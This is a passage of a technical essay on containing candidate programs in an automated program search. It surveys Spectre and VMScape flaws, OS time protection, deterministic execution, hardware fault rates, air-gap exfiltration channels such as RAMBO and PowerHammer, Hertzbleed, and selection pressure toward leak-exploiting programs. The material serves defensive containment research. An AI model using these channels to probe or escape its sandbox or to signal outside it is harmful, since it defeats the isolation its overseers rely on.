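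In the discussion of *Side-channels*, the essay's author said that Spectre cannot work without a clock, shared memory, messages or other unpredictable input. One commenter replied that any leftover unpredictability might serve as a crude timer. For example, a program might insert an instruction between the memory accesses of a rowhammer pattern and judge how long the instruction takes by how soon a bit flips. The commenter did not claim that this would work, and nobody in the discussion had tried it.

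The attacking program in the Cloudflare attack could use messages it sent and received while running as a timer, so the attack does not refute the essay. A candidate program that receives its input at the start, runs as a single task and returns one result at the end has no such timer, but these restrictions alone do not remove every source of variation.

### Separate processes and time protection

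An evaluator can, like Chrome, keep secrets out of the process that runs untrusted code. If speculative execution gets past a bounds check, the candidate can then read only memory in its own process. Candidates in a blind search usually contain nothing that must be hidden from one another, so many of them can share a process as long as the scores and expected answers are kept outside it. This avoids starting a new process for every candidate, which would be slow in a search that runs millions of them.

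Separate processes still share caches and branch records. Ge and colleagues therefore proposed *time protection*, a set of measures by which an operating system stops programs from affecting one another's timing, and built it into an experimental version of seL4. It combines several techniques:

- *Flushing* clears the small caches and branch records inside a core whenever the core switches from one protected group of programs to another.
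- *Partitioning* gives each group its own part of the larger caches.
- *Padding* makes every switch take the same time. Otherwise the time needed for flushing would reveal how much data the previous program had changed.
- Each group also gets its own copy of the kernel. With a shared kernel, one program could send another 395 bits per second just by choosing which kernel functions to call.

Partitioning works because each page of memory, usually 4 kilobytes, can go only into certain parts of a cache. The operating system decides which pages each program receives, and so which parts of the cache it uses. A cache of size *S* that can hold each line in any of *w* places has *S* ÷ (*w* × page size) separate parts. The 256-kilobyte second-level cache on the team's Intel machine, with *w* = 8, has 256 ÷ (8 × 4) = 8 parts. The 32-kilobyte first-level cache has only one, so the kernel has to flush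 it instead of dividing it.

Ge and colleagues measured how much one program could learn about another from each observation. On the Intel machine, the first-level data cache leaked about 4 bits without protection and 0.0006 bits with time protection, an amount they could not distinguish from zero. Time protection reduced the second-level cache's leak from 2.7 bits to 0.05. They attributed most of the remaining leak to a part of the processor that fetches data in advance, because turning it off reduced the leak to 0.0064 bits.

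The protection added little overhead. Switching between groups took 30 microseconds on the Intel machine, compared with less than 1 microsecond without protection and 271 microseconds for flushing every cache. The team also ran benchmark programs alongside an attacker, switching every 10 milliseconds. With half the cache and full padding, the program most sensitive to partitioning ran 5.5 percent slower on the Intel machine, and the least sensitive 0.1 percent slower. One program on an Arm machine ran 2 percent faster because the attacker could no longer push the program's data out of the cache.

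These figures do not include the capacity lost by keeping other cores idle. Programs on different cores share the connection to memory, and one can signal to another by varying how heavily it uses that connection. The hardware has no exact way to divide it, so to prevent deliberate signalling, Ge and colleagues let only one group run at a time across the whole machine. If each candidate is its own group and uses one core, a 16-core machine will have 15 cores idle. An evaluator that doesn't need to isolate candidates from one another can avoid most of this loss by putting them all in one group.

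Better hardware support makes flushing simpler. Wistoff and Schneider (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, added an instruction to a simple RISC-V processor that clears the hidden state inside a core and slows the processor by about 2 percent. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, adapted the idea to a more complex core that executes instructions out of order, and measured a 1 percent slowdown. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes time protection mathematically, in a form that researchers can connect to seL4's existing confidentiality proofs. Any such proof still depends on the processor clearing everything it is supposed to clear.

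### Flaws between virtual machines in 2025 and 2026

Virtual machines also share processors, and researchers are still finding Spectre flaws that cross the boundary between guest and host. In September 2025 a group at ETH Zurich published VMScape, which affects KVM. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)* explains that existing defences had dealt with only the most obvious way for a guest to influence the host's branch predictions. According to Ubuntu's *VMSCAPE* (2025), they did not adequately protect host processes such as QEMU. A guest could make the processor mispredict while running QEMU, then recover QEMU's data from the traces this left.

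The VMScape attack worked on an unmodified QEMU and read 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4 processor. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that the attack located and extracted a secret within 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes). According to the Linux kernel documentation, the flaw affects AMD's Zen processors and several generations of Intel processors. Linux now clears the record of past branches after a guest runs and before the host process resumes.

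This fix is still necessary without QEMU's virtual devices, because even the smallest sandbox for sorting candidates eventually returns control to an evaluator on the host, and the evaluator's branches can be influenced in the same way.

Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, describes Branch Target Reuse, a flaw made public in September 2026 that affects software that compiles programs while it runs. When such software replaces one program with another in the same memory, the processor may still store where the old program's jumps led. It can then briefly run the new program from the wrong place. The flaw is especially relevant to program search because an evaluator that compiles one candidate after another may reuse memory in this way millions of times.

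Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* reports that researchers read arbitrary memory on recent Intel processors through a small compiler inside the Linux kernel. They also showed the technique working with WebAssembly in Firefox, but did not build a complete browser attack. Linux now clears the processor's branch predictions when this compiler reuses memory. An evaluator with its own compiler needs a similar measure or must keep its secrets in a separate process.

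The list of affected processors also changes. In November 2026, AMD corrected its earlier statement that its Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable to two timing flaws disclosed in July 2025. It also added a third flaw, which may let a program infer data in the first-level cache. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that Google had already protected its virtual machines from one another and the host from its guests. Google rated the problem as medium severity, and neither company reported any attacks. But programs inside the same virtual machine remained exposed until the customer installed an operating system fix and then stopped and restarted the machine. An engineer who runs the evaluator and the candidates as separate processes in one of these rented machines therefore has to install the fix, which some versions of Linux did not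 yet have.

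## Deterministic execution and what it hides from a program

The timing attacks on Chrome and Cloudflare needed a clock or a substitute for one, such as messages from another computer. The essay *Side-channels* argues more broadly that if nothing that reaches a program varies with its surroundings, the program cannot learn anything about the machine or the room it runs in.

### The argument in steps

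1. A deterministic program computes a mathematical function, so the same input always gives the same output.
2. The machine computes that function correctly.
3. Every correct machine therefore produces the same output from the same input, whatever its temperature, location or owner. The same is true of every intermediate value, because the program's rules fix those too.
4. A program can use a fact only if some value it computes depends on that fact.
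5. So the only outside facts a program can use are those it can infer from its inputs.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, because midday heat affected how the GPUs set their voltage and clock speed. Anyone with a clock could notice this, but a deterministic program without one could not, because it would compute the same numbers at noon and at midnight.

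The argument doesn't apply to a program's effects on its surroundings. A deterministic program still warms the chip and determines its output. As with pure programs, room temperature can still change the running time that the evaluator measures.

One commenter on *Side-channels* called the argument circular because outside information can enter only through some kind of variation, so a machine without variation excludes it by definition. The objection is largely right, so the real disputes are about the argument's second step and what counts as an input.

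### The two conditions

The first condition is that the inputs should be just as likely in a universe with different physics, where a species other than humans built the computers. A program that learns Go by playing against itself meets this condition because its only input is the rules. The essay also suggests a Newtonian physics simulator filled with randomly shaped objects, which is riskier but more useful to engineers. Large collections of web text fail the condition badly.

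The second condition is deterministic execution. The program must have no clock, no network and no source of randomness. It must also have no *races*, in which the result depends on which of two parallel tasks finishes first. The essay also requires error-correcting memory. A program can still use a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers, since that is another input.

Each condition is useful alone, but the guarantee requires both. A deterministic program can still learn virology if it is trained on web text, and a program with harmless inputs can still look it up if it has a network connection.

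The search for a sorting routine easily meets the first condition if its only inputs are the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3. But a candidate program's own text also counts as an input. Blind search assembles that text from a short list of instructions, but a language model may write facts about processors into it before the program runs, and deterministic execution cannot remove them.

### Rounding errors

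Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. In the common 64-bit format, the next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives a value halfway between them, which the processor rounds back down to 2⁵³. The order of addition therefore matters:

(2⁵³ + 1) + 1 = 2⁵³

2⁵³ + (1 + 1) = 2⁵³ + 2

A program that adds up the list [2⁵³, 1, 1] can detect from the rounding which pair of numbers the machine added first. A commenter on the essay described a function that splits a long list among eight processor cores and combines their totals. Its rounding errors would reveal the division into eight. The commenter suggested that an AI with enough clues like this might identify the processor design and guess where an attack would work.

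Differences of this kind are common in practice. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that a language model's output can change with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size (how many requests the computer handles together), even if the model, prompt and software are identical. Batch size changes with load, so the rounding errors on a language-model service depend partly on how many other people are using it. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that these changes in batch size are the main reason such services give inconsistent answers.

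These cases break the second condition, so they don't refute the argument. A sum that changes with the number of cores is not a function of the list alone. The remedy is to specify the order of every addition in the language, so that every machine rounds the same way.

The number format itself still reveals something about its designers. The essay calls this harmless because binary floating point is a natural choice, and guesses that at least 10 percent of alien computers would share one of its odder features, a special way of storing numbers very close to zero. If so, the feature reveals at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits about the designers. The commenter replied that many such choices add up, which is true, but they are the same in every run and so reveal nothing about current conditions. An engineer can also avoid the problem by using only fixed-size integers, as the sorting candidates do.

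### How often the hardware is wrong

The essay's author accepted that no hardware is perfect, but estimated that faults would be too rare to matter. The estimate used a rate of 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours, and 1 to 3 million device-hours to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The expected number of faults is then between

0.2 × 1 million ÷ 1 billion = 0.0002

and

20 × 3 million ÷ 1 billion = 0.06.

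The training time is about right. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) puts it at nearly 300 GPU-years, or about 2.6 million hours.

The fault rate is more doubtful. It seems to come from *Memory Errors in Modern Systems* (Sridharan, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2015), which studied two American government supercomputers. For memory from three manufacturers, the study measured 21.7, 1.8 and 0.2 faults per billion hours, counting only faults that ordinary error correction might fail to detect. But these rates are for a single memory chip, which the study calls a "device", and each supercomputer node had 288 chips. Multiplying by 288 raises the estimate for GPT-3 to between 0.06 and 17 faults, though this is only a rough correction because GPUs have a different kind and number of memory chips.

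The estimate also leaves out faults in the processor. In *silent data corruption*, hardware calculates a wrong result and reports no error. Error-correcting memory doesn't help, because the result is already wrong when it is stored. Meta (2025) reports that silent corruption now occurs at a rate of about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older kind of random bit flip. Error correction may also not cover the parts of a GPU that fail most often. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports, from the error logs of a system with 1,168 GPUs, that the memory, which has error correction, went more than 30 times as long between errors as the other GPU hardware.

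Two of Meta's training runs can be compared directly. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs with 678 interruptions, 37 of which involved silent corruption or other numerical errors. The paper doesn't give the length of the job, but it reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, a common arrangement, the job used about 57 million GPU-hours.

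| Training run | GPU-hours | Faults expected at the essay's rates | Interruptions observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (54 days) | 20.7 million | 0.004 to 0.4 | 6 |
| Job on 32,000 GPUs | about 57 million | 0.01 to 1.1 | 37 |

The Llama 3 figure equals about 290 interruptions per billion GPU-hours, more than 14 times the top of the essay's range. Both counts exclude undetected corruption.

Google's figures are higher still. Its system for training Gemini 2.5 automatically repeated any step with suspicious measurements. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), it repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats were due to real hardware corruption. Corruption therefore affected about one step in 6,700 (0.0025 × 0.06 = 0.00015), although each step involved many thousands of chips.

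The essay's claim that a program will probably encounter no faults is therefore wrong for large training runs, but it still holds for a small program search. At the Llama 3 rate, one GPU would average about 0.0002 faults in a month of running. All these figures are for accidental faults, and a program that hammers memory can cause many more.

### What a program could learn from a fault

The essay's fallback argument was that even if a few faults got through, they would be random, and a program could not extract useful information from them.

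Faults are not entirely random. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), based on Facebook's data centres, found that silent corruption can come from the characteristics of a particular device and is repeatable. Meta adds that it depends on the data and on the device's voltage, clock frequency, temperature and age. A program that detected such a fault might learn something about the condition of its chip.

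A program that could count temporary memory faults, and knew who had made the memory, could in principle estimate the computer's altitude. Sridharan and colleagues studied two supercomputers with nearly identical memory, one in Los Alamos at 7,320 feet and the other near sea level in Oakland. In one manufacturer's chips, temporary faults were 2.9 times as common at the higher site, probably because of cosmic radiation. In another manufacturer's chips, they were slightly less common there.

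A program would need to detect quite a few memory faults to infer temperature from them, and error correction repairs most faults before a program can detect them. The link to temperature is also unreliable. Ferreira, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Memory Failures on a Petascale Arm System*, found no strong relationship between temperature and correctable memory errors, though their machine stayed within a narrow temperature range.

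So the essay's main conclusion holds in a narrower form. A program might learn from faults that its chip is hot or defective, but no known mechanism would let it learn anything about virology from them. The rowhammer timer that a commenter suggested is a more serious possibility. It is untested, but it might make Spectre attacks possible again.

Deterministic execution also makes faults easier to catch. Two correct runs must agree on every bit, so any difference means at least one of them went wrong. The second run should use a different machine, because a defective chip may make the same mistake twice. Google finds the faulty device by comparing checksums, short numbers computed from each device's intermediate results. Finding it takes a few minutes, whereas on earlier large runs it could take many hours. An evaluator that compares two runs and rejects any mismatch will rarely accept a corrupted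 result.

### Blockchain virtual machines

Some systems already depend on exact repeatability. On a blockchain such as Ethereum, many computers run the same small program, called a *smart contract*, and have to agree on its result to keep a shared record. They could not agree if the result depended on the processor, so the virtual machines that run these contracts have to be deterministic.

Some blockchains use WebAssembly for this purpose. According to the essay, it was straightforward to adapt, but neither standard WebAssembly runtimes nor the popular sandboxes Docker and Xen are fully deterministic by default. One source of variation is undefined calculations such as 0 ÷ 0. Under the floating-point standard, the result is "not a number", which can have many bit patterns, and processors differ in which one they produce. A deterministic runtime replaces them all with a single pattern. It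 also has to prevent parallel tasks from sharing memory or exchanging messages in an unpredictable order, though a task may wait for another's finished result.

To give the same guarantee, an evaluator needs a step limit instead of a time limit, because a time limit may stop a candidate on a slow machine but not on a fast one.

Blockchains do not try to hide the outside world from a program. An Ethereum contract can read the time recorded for the current block of transactions. Every computer running the contract supplies the same value, so execution is still deterministic, but the contract learns the date. A program search that copied this design would have to remove that input.

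### The cost on graphics processors

The essay's author thought that machine learning could become deterministic without being noticeably slower than current best practice. *Gemini* (2023) gives this some support. It describes the infrastructure for Google's largest model at the time as fully deterministic, and credits it with helping to keep training stable. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry.

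Deterministic execution makes some individual calculations much slower. During training, many groups of GPU threads contribute to the same sum, and the fastest method is to add each contribution as it arrives. A deterministic version has to add them in a fixed order, so some threads must wait. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that determinism reduces throughput by up to 38 percent in FlashAttention-3 and 25 percent in FlashAttention-4, two widely used programs for *attention*, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. The loss for a whole training run should be smaller, since attention is only part of the work. *DASH* recovers some of the lost speed through better scheduling, making the deterministic backward pass of attention, which calculates how to adjust the model, up to 1.28 times as fast.

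Salpekar and colleagues used deterministic training more sparingly. They ran it on single servers to find faulty hardware, and had to turn off several optimisations to do so.

Running a trained model deterministically also adds overhead. After Thinking Machines Lab published calculations whose results don't depend on batch size, the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, added them to their system. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this added about 34 percent overhead. Another project, LLM-42, runs the fast calculation first, then checks the results and redoes those that fail, so its overhead depends on how much of the traffic needs deterministic results.

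Even if a GPU gives the same result every time, a program may be able to tell which type of GPU it is running on, because another type may consistently round differently. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* presents ReproFuse, a system that addresses this problem. For a model's linear layers, which mainly multiply large tables of numbers, ReproFuse produced identical bits on three GPU designs in every test, and it was considerably faster than the previous best method.

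How much a determinism requirement restricts a program search depends on what the candidates do. Sorting routines that use only whole numbers and run on one core are already deterministic. In a search for fast GPU code, an evaluator that requires exact repeatability must reject some of the fastest candidates, because they get part of their speed from adding numbers in whatever order they arrive.

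## Power, radio, sound and heat

A deterministic program cannot get information about the room it runs in, but running it still has physical effects there. The current the computer draws changes as the program runs, and these changes produce radio waves, sound and heat that someone outside may be able to measure.

### Why computation has physical effects

A processor represents bits as voltages on tiny wires. Each wire, together with the transistors it controls, holds a little charge, much like the capacitor in a memory cell. When a bit changes from 0 to 1, charge flows in from the power supply, and when it changes back, the charge flows out to ground. A wire that keeps its value draws very little. The power that switching uses is roughly

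*P* = α × *C* × *V*² × *f*,

where *C* is the total capacitance of the wires, *V* is the supply voltage, *f* is the clock frequency (the number of cycles per second), and α is the fraction of the capacitance that charges in an average cycle.

A program mainly affects α. Heavy arithmetic switches more wires than waiting for memory does, and the data also affect how many switch. Replacing 0111 with 1000 changes four bits, while replacing it with 0110 changes only one. In *Hertzbleed*, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues measured these differences on Intel processors. Power use rose with the number of bits that changed from one value to the next and, separately, with the number of 1s in the values. The position of the 1s also affected it.

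A processor that uses 65 watts at about 1 volt draws about 65 amperes, so a change of a few percent is more than an ampere. A changing current in a wire creates changing electric and magnetic fields, so the wire acts as an antenna. The wires between processor and memory are long and carry signals that switch at a regular rate. Memory with a 1.6-gigahertz clock therefore emits radio waves at around 1.6 gigahertz and at multiples of that frequency.

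Some of the variation also travels back along the power cable. Coils and capacitors in the power circuits flex slightly as the current changes, which makes a faint sound. Fans get louder as the chip warms up. Nearly all the electrical energy ends up as heat, which spreads slowly, so the temperature outside the computer follows its activity over minutes rather than milliseconds.

### Sending data from a disconnected computer

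Researchers usually study these effects on *air-gapped* computers, which have no network connection. A program already on the computer varies its activity to encode data, and a receiver outside decodes the signal.

*GSMem* (Guri, Kachlon and colleagues, 2015) used memory traffic to produce radio signals at mobile-phone frequencies, which a nearby phone with altered firmware could receive. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) also used radio from the memory wires, writing to memory in bursts to send a 1 and pausing to send a 0. *PowerHammer* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) varied the processor's workload and measured the current on the building's wiring.

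More recently, in *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) switched USB devices between active and inactive states. A phone charging from the computer could detect the changes, as could a person watching a USB mouse. The table also includes older experiments with heat and ultrasound, with figures taken from comparisons in *SPECTER* and in *Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025).

| Experiment | Physical effect | Receiver | Distance | Data rate |
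|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSMem | Radio from memory wires | Mobile phone | 1 to 5.5 m | — |
| GSMem | Radio from memory wires | Dedicated radio receiver | Over 30 m | — |
| RAMBO | Radio from memory wires | Software-defined radio | 3 m | 1,000 bits per second |
| RAMBO | Radio from memory wires | Software-defined radio | 7 m | 100 bits per second |
| PowerHammer | Current in the power line | Sensor on the computer's power cable | At the cable | 1,000 bits per second |
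| PowerHammer | Current in the power line | Sensor in the floor's electrical panel | At the panel | 10 bits per second |
| SPECTER | USB power control | Phone charging from the computer | Length of the cable | 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second |
| SPECTER | USB power control | Person or camera | Line of sight | 1 bit per second |
| MOSQUITO | Ultrasound from speakers | Speakers or headphones used as microphones | 8 m | 10 to 166 bits per second |
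| BitWhisper | Heat from the processor | Temperature sensor in the next computer | 0.4 m | 1 to 8 bits per hour |

One megabyte is 8 million bits. At 1,000 bits per second it takes

8,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours. At the electrical panel's 10 bits per second it takes more than nine days, at 1 bit per second about three months, and at BitWhisper's fastest rate 114 years. But many valuable secrets are far smaller than a megabyte. A 4,096-bit encryption key takes about four seconds at 1,000 bits per second.

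A rate of 1,000 bits per second is not a physical limit. Guri also tried rates of 5,000 and above, but mostly got more than 5 percent of the bits wrong. Lampson's point about noisy channels applies here, because an ideal error-correcting code can still deliver about 71 percent of the raw rate if 5 percent of bits flip at random. At a raw rate of 5,000, that is roughly 3,600 bits per second.

Virtual machines offered little protection. RAMBO's error rate stayed below 1 percent when the transmitting program ran inside one, though heavy activity elsewhere on the host could disrupt the signal. PowerHammer was affected more because the hypervisor regularly interrupted the program. Its signal could vary at up to 24 kilohertz on the host but only up to 7 kilohertz in the guest. The power cable was noisy below 5 kilohertz, so the guest's usable band was only about 5 to 7 kilohertz.

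### Microphones that pick up computation

All the receivers in the table have to be near the computer or attached to its wiring. People who plan PC security have therefore often ignored physical emissions, assuming that anyone close enough to measure them could find an easier attack.

*Lend Me Your Ear*, by Genkin, Nissan and colleagues, showed that a laptop's built-in microphone can pick up differences in what its processor is doing. The team's test program alternated between a second of multiplication and a second of reading memory, and the alternation was visible in recordings from six laptop models. An electromagnetic probe picked up the same pattern, but a separate microphone beside the laptop did not, so the signal was not sound. It was strongest near the Escape key, close to both the built-in microphone and the circuits that regulate the processor's voltage. The team concluded that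 the microphone's electronics were probably picking up electromagnetic emissions from those circuits.

Voice calls then carried the signal to the other end, and it survived audio compression in all five applications tested (Skype, Zoom, Google Meet, Mumble and Discord). From the far end of a Mumble call, the team could tell with 96 percent accuracy which of 14 news websites the other laptop was displaying. They also extracted a secret signing key from an encryption library. The attacker needed neither physical access to the laptop nor any code running on it.

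The conditions favoured the attack. The team trained its website classifier on recordings from the same laptop, and each page stayed open for about 40 seconds while nobody scrolled or switched tasks. The encryption library was not designed to resist physical measurement. Even so, the experiment weakens the assumption that an attacker must be nearby. A server that runs a program search rarely has a microphone, but an engineer's laptop does, and the engineer may well be on a call while the search runs.

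*Kraken* (2026) reports an attack that inferred a neural network's parameters from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions at a distance, even through glass. As with the voice calls, the attack relied on emissions from ordinary computation.

### How much a pure program can control

Choi and colleagues distinguish channels that vary the computing load from those that operate a device, such as a speaker or a USB port. A pure program has no operation for controlling a device, so it cannot use ultrasound or USB power. SPECTER also needs administrator rights. But every program creates load, and PowerHammer used only basic processor operations, without special privileges.

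A pure program can vary the load by running a long or a short calculation depending on its input, but its control is crude. RAMBO's transmitter timed each bit with a clock and pauses, and a pure program has neither. The transmitter also used an instruction that avoids keeping written data in the cache, so that the writes went out along the memory wires. As with rowhammer, the compiler and runtime determine which memory accesses happen, and a garbage collector adds others at times the program doesn't control.

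These obstacles matter most for fast channels. A 10-millisecond pause for garbage collection would wipe out ten bits of a signal sent at 1,000 bits per second, but would hardly affect a heat signal, in which each bit takes at least seven and a half minutes. A limit on running time works best against slow channels. A candidate that runs for one second could not send even one bit by heat, but could send up to 1,000 bits by radio at RAMBO's rate if it somehow had the necessary control. None of these experiments used a pure language, so this comparison is an inference from how the channels work.

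A deterministic candidate program also has little information to send, since its activity can encode only what can be derived from its code and inputs. Its emissions matter more if the engineer tests it on confidential data.

### Signals that nothing receives

A signal changes nothing unless something receives it and acts on it. In each air-gap experiment, the researchers chose the encoding and set up a receiver to decode it. If a candidate program in a blind search happened to emit a perfect radio message but no receiver was tuned to it, the message would not affect the candidate's score.

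Radio can also carry data into a machine. Staat and colleagues sent data to circuit boards that had no radio, using the boards' own wiring as an antenna. One ordinary board received 1,000 bits per second from 20 metres away, and all 14 devices they tested were sensitive to radio signals. A similar sensitivity once led a hardware search to evolve a radio receiver. But the receiving program needed low-level control of the chip to configure the pins and read the converter that turns voltages into numbers. A pure candidate can do neither, and a virtual machine without devices has no converter for it to read.

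Almost every modern computer has one kind of receiver built in, the circuits that manage the processor's power. They monitor how much power the processor uses and adjust its speed in response, so a program's power use can change its running time with no outside equipment.

### Hertzbleed

A calculation that takes *n* clock cycles at a frequency of *f* cycles per second takes

*t* = *n* ÷ *f* seconds.

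Modern processors continually adjust their clock frequency, *f*, running fast when they can and slowing down to stay within limits on power and temperature. Wang and colleagues found that *f* can therefore depend on the data being processed. Processing different data uses different amounts of power, which changes the frequency and therefore the running time.

One of the processors tested was designed for a steady 65 watts. Running a mixture of integer and floating-point arithmetic on every core, it stayed at 4.5 gigahertz for about eight seconds, then alternated between 3.9 and 4.0. With integer arithmetic alone, which uses less power, it stayed at 4.5 gigahertz for ten seconds, then alternated between 4.0 and 4.1.

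The team next ran one instruction repeatedly and changed only the number it worked on. The processor alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 gigahertz, and it spent more time at the lower speed when the number contained more 1s. A calculation takes 2.3 percent longer at 4.3 gigahertz than at 4.4, but the measured effect of the data must be smaller because the processor used both speeds in every case.

This undermines constant-time programming, which keeps *n* the same whatever the secret is but doesn't control *f*. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on SIKE, an encryption method, by sending specially chosen messages that made the calculation operate repeatedly on zeros, depending on one bit of the secret key. Working on zeros uses less power, so the processor ran faster and replied sooner. By timing replies over a network, they recovered complete keys from Cloudflare's version in 36 hours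 and Microsoft's in 89.

An unrelated attack has since broken SIKE. According to the researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, later work extended the method to other encryption systems and used it to steal pixels from other websites in Chrome.

Hertzbleed matters for program search even if there are no secrets. The fastest routines for sorting three numbers differ by only a few percent, so a candidate that uses less power might win because the processor runs it at a higher frequency. That is an advantage if the engineer wants the fastest routine on that machine under a heavy load, but it may disappear on another machine. Power limits also apply to the whole processor, so if the evaluator runs one candidate on each core, a candidate that uses a lot of power could slow the others. The Hertzbleed team kept every core busy during its measurements, so a short candidate running alone may never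 reach the limit.

The usual remedy is to turn off *frequency boost*, the feature that lets the processor exceed its base speed. In the team's experiments, this kept the frequency fixed. *Hertzbleed Attack* advises against it as a general fix because it makes computers much slower, and warns that on some systems the frequency may still depend on the data. The slowdown is more acceptable for an evaluator that needs consistent timings than for a commercial server. Intel and AMD had no plans to change the processors' internal code.

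Power-saving can still affect timing when the processor's frequency is fixed. *GATEBLEED* (2025) describes a timing difference in an Intel unit for multiplying matrices, which has its own power-saving states. With the processor fixed at 800 megahertz, the difference was still 9,000 cycles, or about 11 millionths of a second. A candidate program that uses this unit might therefore run faster if an earlier program has left the unit switched on.

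### Shielding, filtering, distance and constant activity

A metal enclosure, or *Faraday cage*, blocks radio waves. Guri tested copper shielding that lets through less than one ten-billionth of a signal's power (an attenuation of more than 100 decibels) and found that it blocked RAMBO effectively. Shielding has drawbacks in cost and upkeep, and it works poorly against slowly changing magnetic fields. Guri and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, ODINI, in which the processor's magnetic signals passed through a Faraday cage. Soundproofing material that muffles a computer also obstructs the air that cools it.

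The power cable has to pass through the enclosure, so it needs a filter. Most filters are designed to stop high-frequency interference, in line with regulations that start at 150 or 450 kilohertz, but PowerHammer used frequencies below 24 kilohertz. A filter that blocks these lower frequencies, installed in the electrical panel, would protect against a sensor there but not against one on the computer's own cable.

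Distance is a simpler defence. Relative to background noise, RAMBO's signal was a thousand times weaker at 7 metres than at half a metre. Organisations that handle secrets therefore keep radio receivers several metres away from sensitive computers. But the safe distance depends on the receiver. GSMem reached 5.5 metres with a phone as the receiver and more than 30 metres with better equipment. Distance doesn't help if the computer's own microphone is connected to a call, but unplugging the microphone does.

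These measures leave the computation unchanged. Another approach is to make the computer's activity look the same whatever the program is doing, for instance by running filler calculations whenever it would otherwise be idle. This uses extra energy, and it hides the difference between working and waiting but not the smaller differences caused by the data. Programmers can hide those by combining the data with random numbers, so that the values in the processor no longer match the real ones. Computing on encrypted data has a similar effect.

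Filler calculations can also make Hertzbleed worse. In Wang and colleagues' tests, some instructions used too little power for the processor to reach its power limit, so its frequency didn't vary with the data until the team added a constant background workload. An evaluator that uses filler to disguise its candidates should therefore fix the processor's frequency too.

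## When selection favours a program that uses a leak

A running candidate can warm the chip, push other programs' data out of a shared cache and, on vulnerable memory, flip bits. A blind search will come to favour candidates with such an effect only if four things are true:

- Some candidate produces the effect by chance.
- The effect reaches that candidate's score before the search decides what to keep.
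- The effect helps that candidate more than it helps its rivals.
- The effect happens again when the evaluator reruns the program, or when the search makes altered copies of it.

A cosmic ray could flip a bit in the memory where the evaluator stores a sorting routine's running time and make the routine appear twice as fast as it is. The search may keep the routine because of this fault. But nothing in the routine's instructions caused the fault, so its copies are no more likely than other candidates to benefit from one like it. Another routine might read its data in an order that keeps the data in the cache from one run to the next. Its later runs are faster, and so are those of its copies, because they read in the same order. The search will therefore favour that reading order.

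In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that evolution happens wherever there is replication, variation and competition. An evolutionary program search has all three. The four conditions above are narrower because they concern whether evolution acts on one particular side effect.

### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price developed in the early 1970s to describe natural selection, makes these conditions precise. It gives the change in the average amount of a trait from one generation to the next:

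Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) ÷ *w̄*

Here *z* is the amount of the trait in a candidate, such as how much it heats the chip. The candidate's *fitness*, *w*, is the number of descendants it leaves in the next generation, counting exact and altered copies. A bar or an E marks an average over all candidates. Δ*z* is the difference between a candidate's trait and the average trait of its descendants. The *covariance*, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the average of *w* × *z* minus *w̄* × *z̄*. It is positive if candidates with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants.

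*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) shows that the equation follows from the definition of an average. A candidate's *w* descendants have an average trait of *z* + Δ*z*, so the new average for the whole population is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)) ÷ *w̄*. Subtracting the old average, *z̄*, and separating out the part with Δ*z* gives the two terms. The first is the change due to selection. The second, the *transmission term*, covers everything that makes descendants differ from their parents.

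All four conditions appear in the equation. The covariance is zero if no candidate has the trait. Barring a chance correlation, it is also zero if the trait doesn't affect the score or helps every candidate equally. If the trait doesn't recur in descendants, the transmission term cancels any gain from selection.

For a worked example, suppose 1 percent of candidates have a side effect that gives them a 20 percent advantage, so that they leave 1.2 descendants for every one that other candidates leave. Let *z* be 1 for candidates with the effect and 0 for the rest. The average of *z* is then the share of candidates with the effect, *q*. If the advantage is *s*, the average fitness is 1 + *sq* and the covariance is *sq*(1 − *q*). If every descendant inherits the effect, the transmission term is zero and the share grows in the first generation by

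*sq*(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 + *sq*) = 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 1.002 ≈ 0.002,

or from 1 percent to about 1.2 percent. The ratio of candidates with the effect to candidates without it grows by a factor of 1.2 in each generation. It starts at 1 to 99, so it reaches 1 to 1 when 1.2ⁿ = 99, which gives
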